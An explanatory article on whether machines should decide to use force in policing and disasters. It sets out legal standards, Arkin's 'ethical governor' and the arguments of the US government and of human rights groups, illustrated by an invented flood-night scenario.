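# Automated decisions to use force in emergencies

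## What is being decided, and what "automated" can mean

Police officers, and the soldiers who sometimes support them in a disaster, may have only seconds to decide whether to use force against someone. Use of force means the physical coercion of a person by or for an authority. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* (2022), counts everything from restraining someone by hand or with handcuffs to using batons, tear gas, Tasers or guns. Machines already do part of this work in war, where air-defence systems on ships find and track incoming missiles automatically. People disagree about whether a machine should take over any part of it in a riot, a flood or a sudden attack. This debate is easily confused because "the decision" is several decisions and people call quite different arrangements "automated".

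An invented case helps to distinguish them. On the third night of a flood, two police officers and two soldiers guard a raised road that leads to the district's only hospital with power. Their radios have worked perhaps half the time since dusk. A little after two in the morning, they receive a broken message about shots near the pumping station and armed men who may be heading for the hospital. Twenty minutes later, the patrol's small drone picks up seven people walking along the road towards them, about 150 metres away. Three of the seven carry something long and thin that, on the drone's heat camera, could be a rifle or an oar. Then one of them starts to run.

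### The steps of the decision

The patrol has to settle six things, and a machine could in principle take over any of them.

| Step | What the patrol has to settle | What a machine would do in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is anyone there? | Pick human shapes out of the heat image and raise an alert |
| Classify | Who are they, and what are they carrying? | Label each object "rifle" or "not a rifle", with a confidence score |
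| Judge the danger | Will they hurt someone, and how soon? | Combine labels, movement and the radio report into an estimate of threat |
| Choose a response | Wait, call out, block the road, use pepper gel, shoot? | Recommend an option, or rule one out |
| Act | Carry it out | Sound the warning, release the gel or fire |
| Stop | Is the danger over? | Cease when the person turns back, lies down or drops the object |

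Classifying and judging the danger are easy to confuse. A better camera might establish that the long object a man is holding is a rifle, but he might still be a shopkeeper, an off-duty officer or a farmer looking for dry ground. Whether he is a threat depends on what he is about to do. Stopping deserves its own row for a similar reason. A person who was dangerous when the first shot hit him may be harmless two seconds later, and whoever or whatever is applying the force has to detect the change.

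### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing one or more of these steps to a machine. It can limit the use of force. For example, a lock that keeps a rifle from firing while a child is in the line of fire takes over part of the choice of response, but it can only prevent a shot.

Using force from a distance is different from delegating the decision to a machine. Sinclair (2018), in *Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms*, sorts police robots into remotely operated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones. The robot that Dallas police used to kill a gunman in 2016 was remotely operated, since officers steered it and set off its explosive. Blanchard (2023), in *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict*, complains that when San Francisco's police proposed in 2022 to use bomb-disposal robots for deadly force, journalists wrote about the robots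 as if they were autonomous weapons.

Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) uses much the same definition. After activation, the weapon performs every step in the table.

Most proposals keep a human either "in the loop", where a person must approve each use of force, or "on the loop", where the machine acts unless a person stops it. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, gives the French-made Crotale air-defence system as an example of the second arrangement. Crotale automates the decisions in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has a limited time to override its choice of sensor. In either arrangement, Bode reports, air-defence operators often have only a couple of seconds to decide about the use of force.

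The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing, which matters a lot on a road where the radios work half the time. If the officer in the loop is distracted, confused or cut off, the machine does not fire. With an officer on the loop, it fires anyway, unless its designers have made it halt when the link drops.

Neither phrase specifies how much the machine has decided before the person gets involved. Suppose the drone's software finds the seven people, labels three objects as rifles, rates the group as an imminent threat and recommends firing, and an officer presses "approve". That officer is in the loop, even though the machine has taken the first three steps and much of the fourth. An officer who studies the raw image and then uses the software only to aim is also in the loop.

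Outsiders also cannot always tell which arrangement was in use. Bode describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it). A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack militias without human supervision. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator carries out its missions in full, although the company had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. If a weapon has both modes, how much is delegated depends on which one someone selects when it is used.

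### False alarms, misses and expectations

The patrol can misjudge the seven people by treating a harmless person as a threat (a false alarm) or a real threat as harmless (a miss). If it demands less evidence before it responds, it will miss fewer gunmen but stop or shoot more families with oars. Demanding more evidence has the opposite effect. The same trade-off applies to a machine with an adjustable alarm threshold. Better sensors can reduce both errors, but as long as some ambiguity remains, someone has to choose how many of one to accept to avoid the other. With a machine, an engineer or a police commander may make that choice in an office months earlier.

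The base rate describes the situation before anyone looks at the heat image. It is the share of real threats among all the people or events the decider has to judge. If nearly everyone on the roads after a flood is looking for food, relatives or dry ground, the base rate of attackers is low, and even a good detector will raise many alarms over people who mean no harm.

Prior expectation is what the decider believes about the threat before seeing it. The radio message made four tired people expect gunmen. This brought their expectation closer to the facts if the message was right, but further from them if the caller had heard a transformer blow up and there were no gunmen on the road. Software also has prior expectations, which come from the examples its designers trained it on and any reports its operators feed into it.

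This vocabulary covers errors in judging the threat, but not the use of too much force against a threat that was judged correctly. The legal tests address excessive force.

### What the law requires

For policing, the standard international reference is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). They are guidance, not a treaty, but human rights bodies use them to decide whether a use of force was arbitrary. Under the necessity test, officials may use force only if other means have failed or hold no promise of success. Under the proportionality test, the aim must also be worth the harm. If shooting a man were the only way to stop him from wading off with a stolen television, the shot would be necessary in a narrow sense but grossly disproportionate to the theft.

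The rule for firearms is stricter. Officials may use them against people only when less extreme means are insufficient, and only in self-defence or defence of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or prevent the escape of someone who presents that danger. They may shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. They must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, with time for people to heed it, unless the warning would endanger someone or be plainly pointless. On the flooded road, the patrol would not yet be justified in shooting someone who is carrying a rifle 150 metres away, but probably would be if that person aimed it at them.

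The principles have a separate rule on violent assemblies, but the ICRC's *Violence and the Use of Force* (2011) interprets it as adding no new grounds for shooting. On this interpretation, the danger to life must still be present, and nobody may fire indiscriminately into a riot to break it up.

The guidance rests on a binding rule, the ban on arbitrary killing in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966. In *General comment No. 36* (2019), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets the ban to mean that police may use potentially lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. The committee also says that a lack of predictability can help make a killing arbitrary, which would be relevant to any weapon whose behaviour its operators cannot foresee.

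Necessity and proportionality apply equally to less-lethal force, such as pepper gel or a Taser, which is intended to stop a person without killing. Such force can still kill, and the ICRC gives the examples of a plastic bullet fired at close range and riot-control gas used in an enclosed space. Blanchard argues that the debate about autonomous weapons has focused on death as the model of harm, so it is of little help with machines that coerce people without killing them, where freedom from domination is one of the goods at stake.

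In the United States the leading case is *Graham v. Connor*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1989. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on, went into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out. A police officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was travelling in. Other officers arrived, took Graham for a drunk, handcuffed him and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. Nothing had happened at the shop, so in the vocabulary above this was a false alarm, which a prior expectation of crime helped to produce.

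The Court set the test and sent the case back without ruling on whether those officers had acted lawfully. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the test is whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight and without regard to the officer's motives. This is looser than the UN's standard because it allows a range of reasonable responses, while the UN principles allow force only as a last resort.

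The Court added that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application", a line that appears in *The "No 20/20 Hindsight" Rule*, training material from the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers (FLETC). The justices were writing about how judges should assess police conduct, not ruling on machines. A machine might behave reasonably by a standard that nobody can write down, but the line means that an engineer who wants to build the American standard into software has no formula to copy.

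The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) makes that task harder. An officer had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive away, the officer jumped onto the car's doorsill and began firing about two seconds later. He fired twice, killing Barnes. The lower courts looked only at those two seconds and found the shooting reasonable. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that courts must weigh all the circumstances, with no time limit, because earlier events can show why a reasonable officer would have seen the same ambiguous movement as threatening or innocent. Software that scores one video frame at a time uses even less context than the lower courts did.

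The rules of war permit more force than the rules of policing. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without first attempting an arrest or waiting for an imminent threat. In war, proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, whereas in policing the harm to the suspect counts too. An ICRC blog post describes the policing rules as more restrictive and traces them to the principle of last resort.

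In Brehm's view, this difference determines how much room the law leaves for autonomous weapons. A machine that recognises a category of people can have some lawful uses where the law allows attacks on that whole category. But human rights law requires a judgement about each individual, which leaves "extremely limited" room for such weapons, and Brehm thinks a person should be actively engaged in every use of force outside combat. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons deal with means of warfare and largely leave out force used outside combat.

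The police rules apply to the two soldiers on the flooded road. An armed conflict inside a country requires protracted violence between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. Riots and isolated acts of violence don't meet that threshold, and looting and scattered gunfire after a flood would normally fall well short of it. The United Nations principles count soldiers who exercise police powers as law enforcement officials, and the UN Human Rights Committee does the same for soldiers on law enforcement missions. A targeting system built for the battlefield would therefore apply the wrong test on that road. The soldiers may make a similar mistake, since the ICRC warns that their training prepares them to face enemies rather than fellow citizens.

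Declaring an emergency does not change this. Under the Covenant, governments may suspend some rights when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation, but never the right to life. They also may not invoke any public emergency to justify departing from the UN principles. A government could not use a state of emergency to let a drone or a patrol shoot on weaker grounds than ordinary policing requires.

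### Three positions and five questions

People who accept all of this law still disagree about whether machines should decide to use force. Some would let a machine decide wherever it makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than people do. Others would have people make every such decision, even where the machine is more accurate. A third group would delegate only limited parts to machines, such as detection, blocking a weapon from firing or some less-lethal responses.

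Five questions divide them:

- How well do people judge threats in seconds? The worse they do, the stronger the case for handing the judgement over.
- What goes wrong when authorities use force in disasters and disorder? If the trouble starts with false reports, a machine that receives the same reports may repeat it.
- How do AI systems fail under those conditions, with poor images, unfamiliar scenes and few real attackers among many harmless people?
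- Is there time for a human decision? A missile may leave none, while seven people on a road at 150 metres may leave a minute or more.
- Can a person who is nominally in charge notice that the machine is wrong, and stop it before it acts?

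## The case for letting machines decide

Suppose tests showed that, on nights like the one on the flooded road, software would shoot fewer harmless people than human patrols do and stop just as many gunmen. A government that still let the patrols decide would be accepting extra deaths among residents, and it would owe them a reason. The case for letting machines decide rests on that comparison, so the machine need not be wise or understand what it is doing.

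Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed this argument as it applies to war, partly with US Army funding. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls being human "the weakest point in the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

### Arkin's six reasons

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin takes his evidence about people largely from a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, published by the US Army Surgeon General's office in 2006. He reports that about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, meaning that they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked someone. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. More than a quarter had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training.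 These are self-reports, so the true rate of abuse may well be higher. They also measure cruelty and confusion about the rules, and give little evidence of how often soldiers honestly mistook a civilian for a fighter, which is the error most likely to kill someone on the flooded road.

Arkin answers this record with six advantages that a robot could have. The first is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is reaching for a gun or a phone has to weigh the man's life against his own. A robot can wait, move closer and let the man shoot at it, and its commander can sacrifice it without losing a soldier. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than any person could before firing.

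Robots also need not feel fear or anger. Here the survey does support Arkin directly, since angry soldiers and marines were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. But some of Arkin's other material counts against emotionless machines. To show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, he cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15% of the men interviewed had fired at the enemy, though 80% had had the chance. Historians have long disputed the figure, but if it is even roughly right, whatever held those men back must also have prevented some wrongful shots, and a machine without emotions would lack that restraint.

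Scenario fulfilment is the habit of reading new information as confirming the situation one already expects. Arkin thinks it was one reason the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that robots "need not be vulnerable" to it. This is a claim about what designers could achieve, and whether it holds depends on what they feed into the machine.

Arkin's last reason concerns misconduct by others. In the survey, 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A robot working alongside them could record and report such acts, and Arkin suggests that its presence alone might make people behave better. He presents no test of this idea. This is also the only advantage on his list that an unarmed machine would fully share.

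### Better than human, within limits

Arkin argues that a robot should obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do in comparable circumstances, ideally without doing its military job any worse. He does not expect it to be perfectly ethical. If a robot met this standard, he argues, using it would save civilian lives and might even be a moral duty. He points out that Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban such weapons, had itself called for using precision-guided munitions in cities to spare civilians.

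Arkin qualifies this conclusion more than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He expects robots to reach the standard "not soon and not easily", and then only in narrow, well-defined military situations. He envisions them working beside human soldiers in wars between states, and does not propose them for near-term use in counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. People would remain responsible for what the robots did. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards, but opposed an outright ban before research had shown whether robots could protect civilians better.

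### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group also built a prototype of the part meant to keep a robot within the law, which they called an ethical governor after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) describes it as a component added between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. The governor can allow a proposed attack, change how the robot carries it out, or block it, but it never proposes an attack itself.

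The governor takes in the proposed action, the sensor data, mission details such as the permitted area, and any outside intelligence from the military network. The sensors have to supply a label for each target, such as "combatant", with a degree of certainty, λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold, τ, that λ must reach. The governor then turns all this into true-or-false statements, such as that the target is inside the permitted area or that it is close to a hospital.

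The rules take the same form. Each one is a small record that gives its type (prohibition or obligation), its legal origin, whether it is currently active, a description in plain English, and a logical formula. The rule protecting cultural property has this formula:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both halves are true, the prohibition applies. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when it may fire. Obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement. For each proposed attack, the governor works through a fixed sequence:

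1. It confirms that someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, and that there is a military need.
2. It checks whether λ has reached τ. If not, the robot holds fire and may move to get a better view.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. A single one that applies blocks the attack.
4. It looks for at least one obligation that applies. If there is none, the robot still holds fire, because permission alone is not enough.
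5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that will destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option does more harm than the target's importance allows, the governor blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, the robot either does nothing or takes a permissible action instead, and the governor reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software and the human operator. The robot therefore holds fire by default and attacks only if every check succeeds.

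The researchers tested this on a simulated drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the area where it was allowed to attack. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the strike. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected bomb-release points that would have damaged either building, found one that spared both, and let the attack proceed, although it might kill the people in the taxi. The figures for blast damage and acceptable civilian harm were hypothetical.

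The prototype showed that a program can apply legal rules if people have first translated them into logic and each fact is already marked true or false. In both scenarios, the drone had confidently identified the enemy before the governor started. Nobody tested the prototype with real sensors or compared it with soldiers facing the same choices.

The governor therefore depends on correct labels. Arkin and colleagues say that they assume accurate identification of targets, and that this was then beyond the state of the art in most situations. Machine vision has improved enormously since, but the governor still relies on the labels it receives. If the drone on the flooded road labels an oar "rifle" and the man carrying it "combatant", with a λ of 0.97 and a τ of 0.95, the governor will treat both labels as facts. Checking λ against τ helps only if the software is less certain when it is more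 likely to be wrong. The map has to be right too, because a prohibition on bombing hospitals does not protect a clinic that opened in a school gym yesterday and is missing from the database.

The governor also has to detect when someone has stopped being a target. If an enemy is wounded or has surrendered, its program makes the robot hold fire and call for troops to take them prisoner. Arkin lists recognising such people among the profound technical problems still to solve. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a Red Cross legal adviser doubted in November 2026 that machines could read the signals that distinguish a soldier who is still fighting from one who is trying to give up.

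### The US government's case

The US government makes a version of Arkin's argument, citing existing weapons as evidence. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty restricting weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. The central claim of the US working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.2, dated 4 November, was that autonomous functions, appropriately used, can "reduce the risks to civilians as compared to weapons without such capabilities" (quoted in Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026). The US argued that existing humanitarian law covers such weapons and proposed five more years of expert work towards non-binding rules. The conference settled on two years of discussion about rules that could be binding or optional (Alabama Public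 Radio, *Killer robots*, 2026).

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for an earlier round of the same talks, makes the argument in detail. It describes how autonomy already protects civilians or soon could. Some munitions destroy or disable themselves after a set time, so children do not find them later. Software can search hours of drone video for civilians a commander would otherwise miss, and can estimate in minutes the damage a planned strike would do. Guided weapons need fewer shots and smaller warheads. The paper's example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a few laser-guided bombs destroyed it.

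That is good evidence for precision, but people had chosen the bridge. The government's own *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes between using autonomy to hit a target the operator has chosen, to inform the operator's choice, and to select targets the operator did not know about when activating the weapon. The dispute in Geneva is mainly about weapons that select their own targets, and the 2018 paper has much less evidence about those. Its closest examples are a bomb whose submunitions search for armoured vehicles and a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A tank has a distinctive shape and heat signature, and in war it is a lawful target whatever its driver intends. A man walking towards a hospital with something long in his hand has no such signature, and whether he is a lawful target depends partly on what he intends.

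In a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States adds that militaries have used two ship defence systems, Aegis and Phalanx, "for decades without controversy". The claim is questionable for Aegis, because the USS Vincennes carried that system when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A defender of autonomy could fairly reply that the ship's crew made the decision to fire.

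The 2018 paper's argument about time matters most for policing. Troops under fire shoot back quickly and have little chance to check who else is nearby. The United States suggests that robots can scout ahead so that fewer people walk into ambushes, that microphones and a computer can locate the source of gunfire in less than a second, and that automatic defences against rockets give commanders time to consider a response. On the night of the flood, such microphones might have shown whether anyone had fired a shot near the pumping station. Of these devices, though, only the rocket defences decide to use force. The others leave that decision to people and give them more time and better information to make it.

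### From war to a flooded town

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a meeting of the UN General Assembly in May 2025 discussed machines that kill in policing as well as on the battlefield. The designers of the governor believe it could be adapted to robots in homes and hospitals. Some of Arkin's reasons hold up better than others outside war.

His strongest point is about self-preservation. The law lets officers shoot to save their own lives, but a robot has no life to save, so only threats to other people could justify a shot by a robot. In *Barnes v. Felix*, the officer was clinging to a moving car when he fired. A robot in his position could have let itself fall off instead. Mike LeBlanc, co-founder of the robot maker Foundation Future Industries, similarly argues that a robot can go through a door so that no soldier has to kick it in without knowing who is armed behind it.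 LeBlanc sells robots, and Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that his company was in talks to supply up to 1,000 of them to the Israeli military, but his point is sound. On the flooded road, a robot could approach the seven people, light up the road and ask what they are carrying.

However, a robot that an officer steers from behind a wall would have the same advantage. Waiting is safe because nobody is standing in front of the gun, whether the officer or the machine decides. Arkin answers that distance deadens people to killing. He cites drone crews in Nevada who kill people in Afghanistan and Iraq, and he describes the result as "numbed killing". This is a serious objection to war by remote control from another continent, but it seems weaker for an officer 150 metres away who is watching people from her own district on a screen and can hear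 them answer. Neither kind of robot can wait indefinitely, because if one of the seven really is a gunman, holding fire endangers the patients and nurses behind the patrol as well as the robot.

The advantage of better sensors applies here too, but sensors help more with identifying objects than with judging intentions. Combining many sources is a more doubtful advantage, because Arkin was imagining a well-equipped army with a working network, and the patrol's radios fail half the time. If five callers repeat the same rumour about armed men, a poorly designed program may also count it as five independent reports.

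The governor's design uses outside intelligence to adjust λ, its certainty about a target, which weakens the claim about scenario fulfilment. Software has no pride invested in its first impression, but a false report of gunmen would still raise λ for every tall figure on the road. The machine also feels no fear, but the commander who sets τ might be afraid after two nights of rumours about armed gangs, and a threshold lowered in panic would apply to every drone in the district.

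The larger difficulty is that few people in a disaster area are attackers. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless people. On a battlefield where half of 10,000 people are attackers, it raises 4,500 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so about 98% of its alarms are right. In a flooded town where 10 people in 10,000 are attackers, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so roughly 96% are wrong. The detector judges individuals equally accurately in both places, but a police chief could learn very little from its success in war about how far to trust its alarms.

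Human officers face the same arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that they would do better. But a machine can watch far more people than a patrol can. Suppose officers are much worse than the detector and wrongly suspect 5% of harmless people, but have time to look closely at only 500. They will wrongly suspect about 25 people, against the machine's 200. The machine will also find more of the attackers, which may justify the extra false alarms if an alarm only prompts a second look. But if an alarm triggers a bullet or a Taser, a machine that judges each person more accurately than an officer could still injure many more of the residents it was meant to protect.

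The governor would need different rules for police work. Arkin and colleagues could use fairly simple logic because the laws of war and the rules of engagement set out relatively clearly what they forbid and require. A police version would need a formula such as ThreatImminent AND NOT LesserMeansAvailable. That formula is easy to write, but it is hard to determine whether it is true of a particular person in an emergency. If, as Arkin holds, such robots are not ready for counterinsurgency because fighters mix with civilians, they are even less ready for a town where almost everyone is a civilian.

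Only the idea of a robot witness applies to policing largely unchanged from war. A machine that records how officers treat people after a flood doesn't need a weapon or have to judge who is dangerous, although a person still has to read its reports.

### An ideal machine against real soldiers

Critics can fairly object that Arkin compares soldiers as surveys found them, angry, exhausted and sometimes cruel, with robots as engineers hope to build them. His argument assumes that the robots will identify their targets correctly, using sensors that did not yet exist when he wrote.

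One reply is that the claim is conditional. Arkin wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and he concluded that people should use robots if they can be shown to do better. Critics can also make the reverse mistake by comparing today's clumsiest machine with a calm, rested officer who notices everything. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what machines cannot do today, and drew a comparison with self-driving cars that avoid pedestrians.

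This reply saves the principle, but the machine's advocates still bear the burden of proof. They would have to test a real system and real officers in the same scenarios, with the same bad images and false radio messages, and count misses as well as false alarms. The test would also have to include the people in command. Arkin lists several causes of war crimes that originate above the soldier who fires, such as unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count. Replacing a frightened private with a robot would not remove these causes, because the robot would receive the same orders, even from a commander who has already decided that the people on the road are looters. Arkin acknowledges that armies may not want to give robots the right to refuse such orders.

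## The case for keeping the decision human

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would not change their minds even if a machine passed such a test. In November 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that no machine should ever have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies, as Common Dreams reported. He also opposes the use of autonomous weapons in policing, even when they are less-lethal (News, *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late*, 2026). In the same statement, he argued that machines cannot keep reassessing whether force is necessary or something milder would do, so any force they used in police work would be unlawful (Blick, *Volker Türk*).

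Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) want similar rules. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. Amnesty says this would keep autonomous weapons out of policing altogether, because police use weapons almost exclusively on people. Human Rights Watch wants the same ban to apply in peacetime. The ICRC is more cautious about the law. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds that using such weapons in law enforcement "would likely be incompatible" with human rights law. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, but only restricting those aimed at objects.

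These organisations usually present their reasons as one cumulative case. The reasons need to be considered separately, because only some of them would weaken as machines improve.

### Reading the person

The tests of necessity and proportionality require someone to judge what a particular person is about to do and how much force that justifies. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that software would do this badly. Companies already sell video systems that they say can spot weapons, but these may not register tone of voice or facial expression. A police officer can relate to a suspect as a fellow human, which helps the officer read the suspect's intentions. An armed robot may also make someone who does not know how to act in front of it afraid or anxious, and may then classify signs of that fear or anxiety as a threat.

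The risk is greater for people whose bodies or movements are unusual. Human Rights Watch describes a researcher's test of the kind of AI model that an autonomous weapon could use. The model predicted that people in wheelchairs would move forwards, and it would have used force against one moving backwards. More data only increased its confidence in the wrong prediction. A system might also mistake a long, shiny cane held close to the body for a gun, much as it might mistake an oar for a rifle on the flooded road.

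This objection is about accuracy, so it depends on the technology. Human Rights Watch partly concedes this, writing that "at least at this point" a machine might miss important clues, though it also thinks a machine is unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does. The objection would not apply to a machine that read people perfectly. The argument also has the reverse of Arkin's flaw. He compared real soldiers with ideal robots, while Human Rights Watch compares the failings of robots with officers at their best. It concedes that soldiers and police sometimes violate rights egregiously, but responds that people can and do respect rights every day. That is true, but it doesn't show how often humans or robots would shoot the wrong person.

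Proportionality is harder to hand over to a machine, because it requires a value judgement as well as a forecast. Christof Heyns, the late UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, thought robots were good with quantities but limited in the qualitative assessments that decisions about human life often need. No sensor can measure how much risk to a nurse justifies killing a man who may be armed. People could settle such questions in advance and have the machine apply their answers, but they cannot foresee every situation. Amnesty argues that a machine following fixed instructions cannot reassess a changing scene, while one that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour becomes unpredictable and so is no longer under meaningful human control. If so, better technology alone would not solve this, because the ability to adapt is what makes the machine unpredictable.

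It would be a mistake, though, to demand that every action be predictable.

Commanders cannot predict what a machine or an experienced officer will do at a roadblock, but they can be fairly confident that the officer will not shoot someone who has dropped his rifle and lain down. If engineers could establish the same limits for the machine, its unpredictability within those limits would matter less. They would have to show that the limits hold in situations nobody had thought to test, which is a demanding standard.

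Amnesty also argues that the law allows only a human being to decide to use force, which would rule out even a perfect machine. It points out that the UN principles refer to police ethics and to persuasion, which presuppose human abilities. But the principles were written in 1990 with human officers in mind, when there was no reason to consider an alternative. The UN Human Rights Committee is less categorical. In the passage that Human Rights Watch quotes from General comment No. 36, the committee opposes developing or using autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts a heavy burden of proof on governments, but a machine could in principle meet the condition. Türk goes further and holds that such force is always unlawful.

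### Talking and waiting

Police are supposed to try non-violent means first, and the UN principles encourage training in persuasion, negotiation and mediation. Human Rights Watch notes that officers often calm a threatening person by appealing to reason, emotions and interests. In 2025 it saw "little prospect" of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could.

That forecast already looks doubtful. Software now converses fluently in many languages, and on the flooded road it might speak one that nobody in the patrol knows. But persuading a frightened man to put down a rifle is harder than conversing with him, because he has to believe that nobody will shoot him afterward. If a machine were designed to be unable to fire at an unarmed person, its promise might be more reliable than an officer's, but the man has no way to check. This obstacle depends on what people believe about machines,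 so it could shrink as they gain experience with them, or grow if that experience is bad.

A robot, on the other hand, can be better than an officer at waiting because, as Arkin argues, it has no life of its own to protect. Whoever does the talking doesn't need to control the weapon, so the patrol could use software to translate and a loudspeaker on the drone to call out, while still deciding for itself whether to shoot.

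Amnesty also argues that good policing depends on trust and direct contact between officers and the public, and that autonomous weapons would depersonalise the most difficult part of that relationship. Greater accuracy would not remove this concern. Amnesty is especially worried about deprived communities, where trust in public institutions is often fragile for good reason. However, people whom the police have mistreated might prefer a machine that applies one published rule to everybody. Amnesty's submission contains no evidence of what these communities want, and this objection is equally speculative.

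### Crowds and protests

Residents who gather outside a relief depot to complain that the food has run out are exercising the right of peaceful assembly. For assemblies, the UN Human Rights Committee drops the exception it makes elsewhere. It wrote in General comment No. 37 (2020) that fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". In June 2020 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, repeated a similar recommendation by UN special rapporteurs, which also covers less-lethal force. Heyns and another UN rapporteur, Maina Kiai, had already written in 2016 that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

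Human Rights Watch gives several reasons why a machine would have trouble judging a crowd. Pushing and shoving do not make an assembly violent. Protesters may wear gas masks or carry mock weapons to make a point, and may wear hoods to protect their privacy. If counter-protesters attack a peaceful march, a camera may show two people hitting each other, and only someone who saw how it began will know which of them is acting in self-defence. Police have to pick out the violent people without treating everyone around them as violent. Better machines could overcome these difficulties, although a crowd would be a much harder test than seven people on an empty road.

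Automated weapons could intimidate people even if they never made mistakes. Human Rights Watch expects that the mere existence of such weapons would deter people from protesting. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power even if they rarely used it. A government that wants to shoot protesters has always needed people willing to do so, and some refuse. Arkin would build robots that reject unlawful orders, but the government that owns the robots can rewrite the rules that define which orders are unlawful.

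A "perfect machine" could mean one that perfectly applies human rights law or one that perfectly obeys its owner. Peaceful protesters would have nothing to fear from the first, provided they knew and believed that it applied the law, but the second would be more dangerous than a clumsy machine. Defenders of automation can answer that protesters already face cameras, tear gas and armed police, and that courts and voters are the remedy for abuse. This answer is reasonable in a country where courts and voters can control the police, but it offers little to people elsewhere, whose governments could buy the same machines.

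### Dignity

Human Rights Watch says its dignity argument would apply even to a weapon that never made an error. The argument concerns the process that leads to someone's death, which must be controlled by someone who understands what a life is worth and what its loss means. On this view, machines cannot understand either, because they do not die or grieve. They also select people using a profile, such as weight, heat or sound, that developers chose long before the encounter, so nobody ever considers the individual who is about to die. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross's weapons unit, makes a similar point in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, saying that such weapons reduce human beings to data that sensors capture and algorithms analyse.

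Human Rights Watch adds that compassion restrains people from killing and that machines lack it. This is a claim about results. If it is correct, machines will kill people whom a human would have spared, and a good enough test would show this. The objection would not apply to a machine that spared all those people, and only the argument about process would remain.

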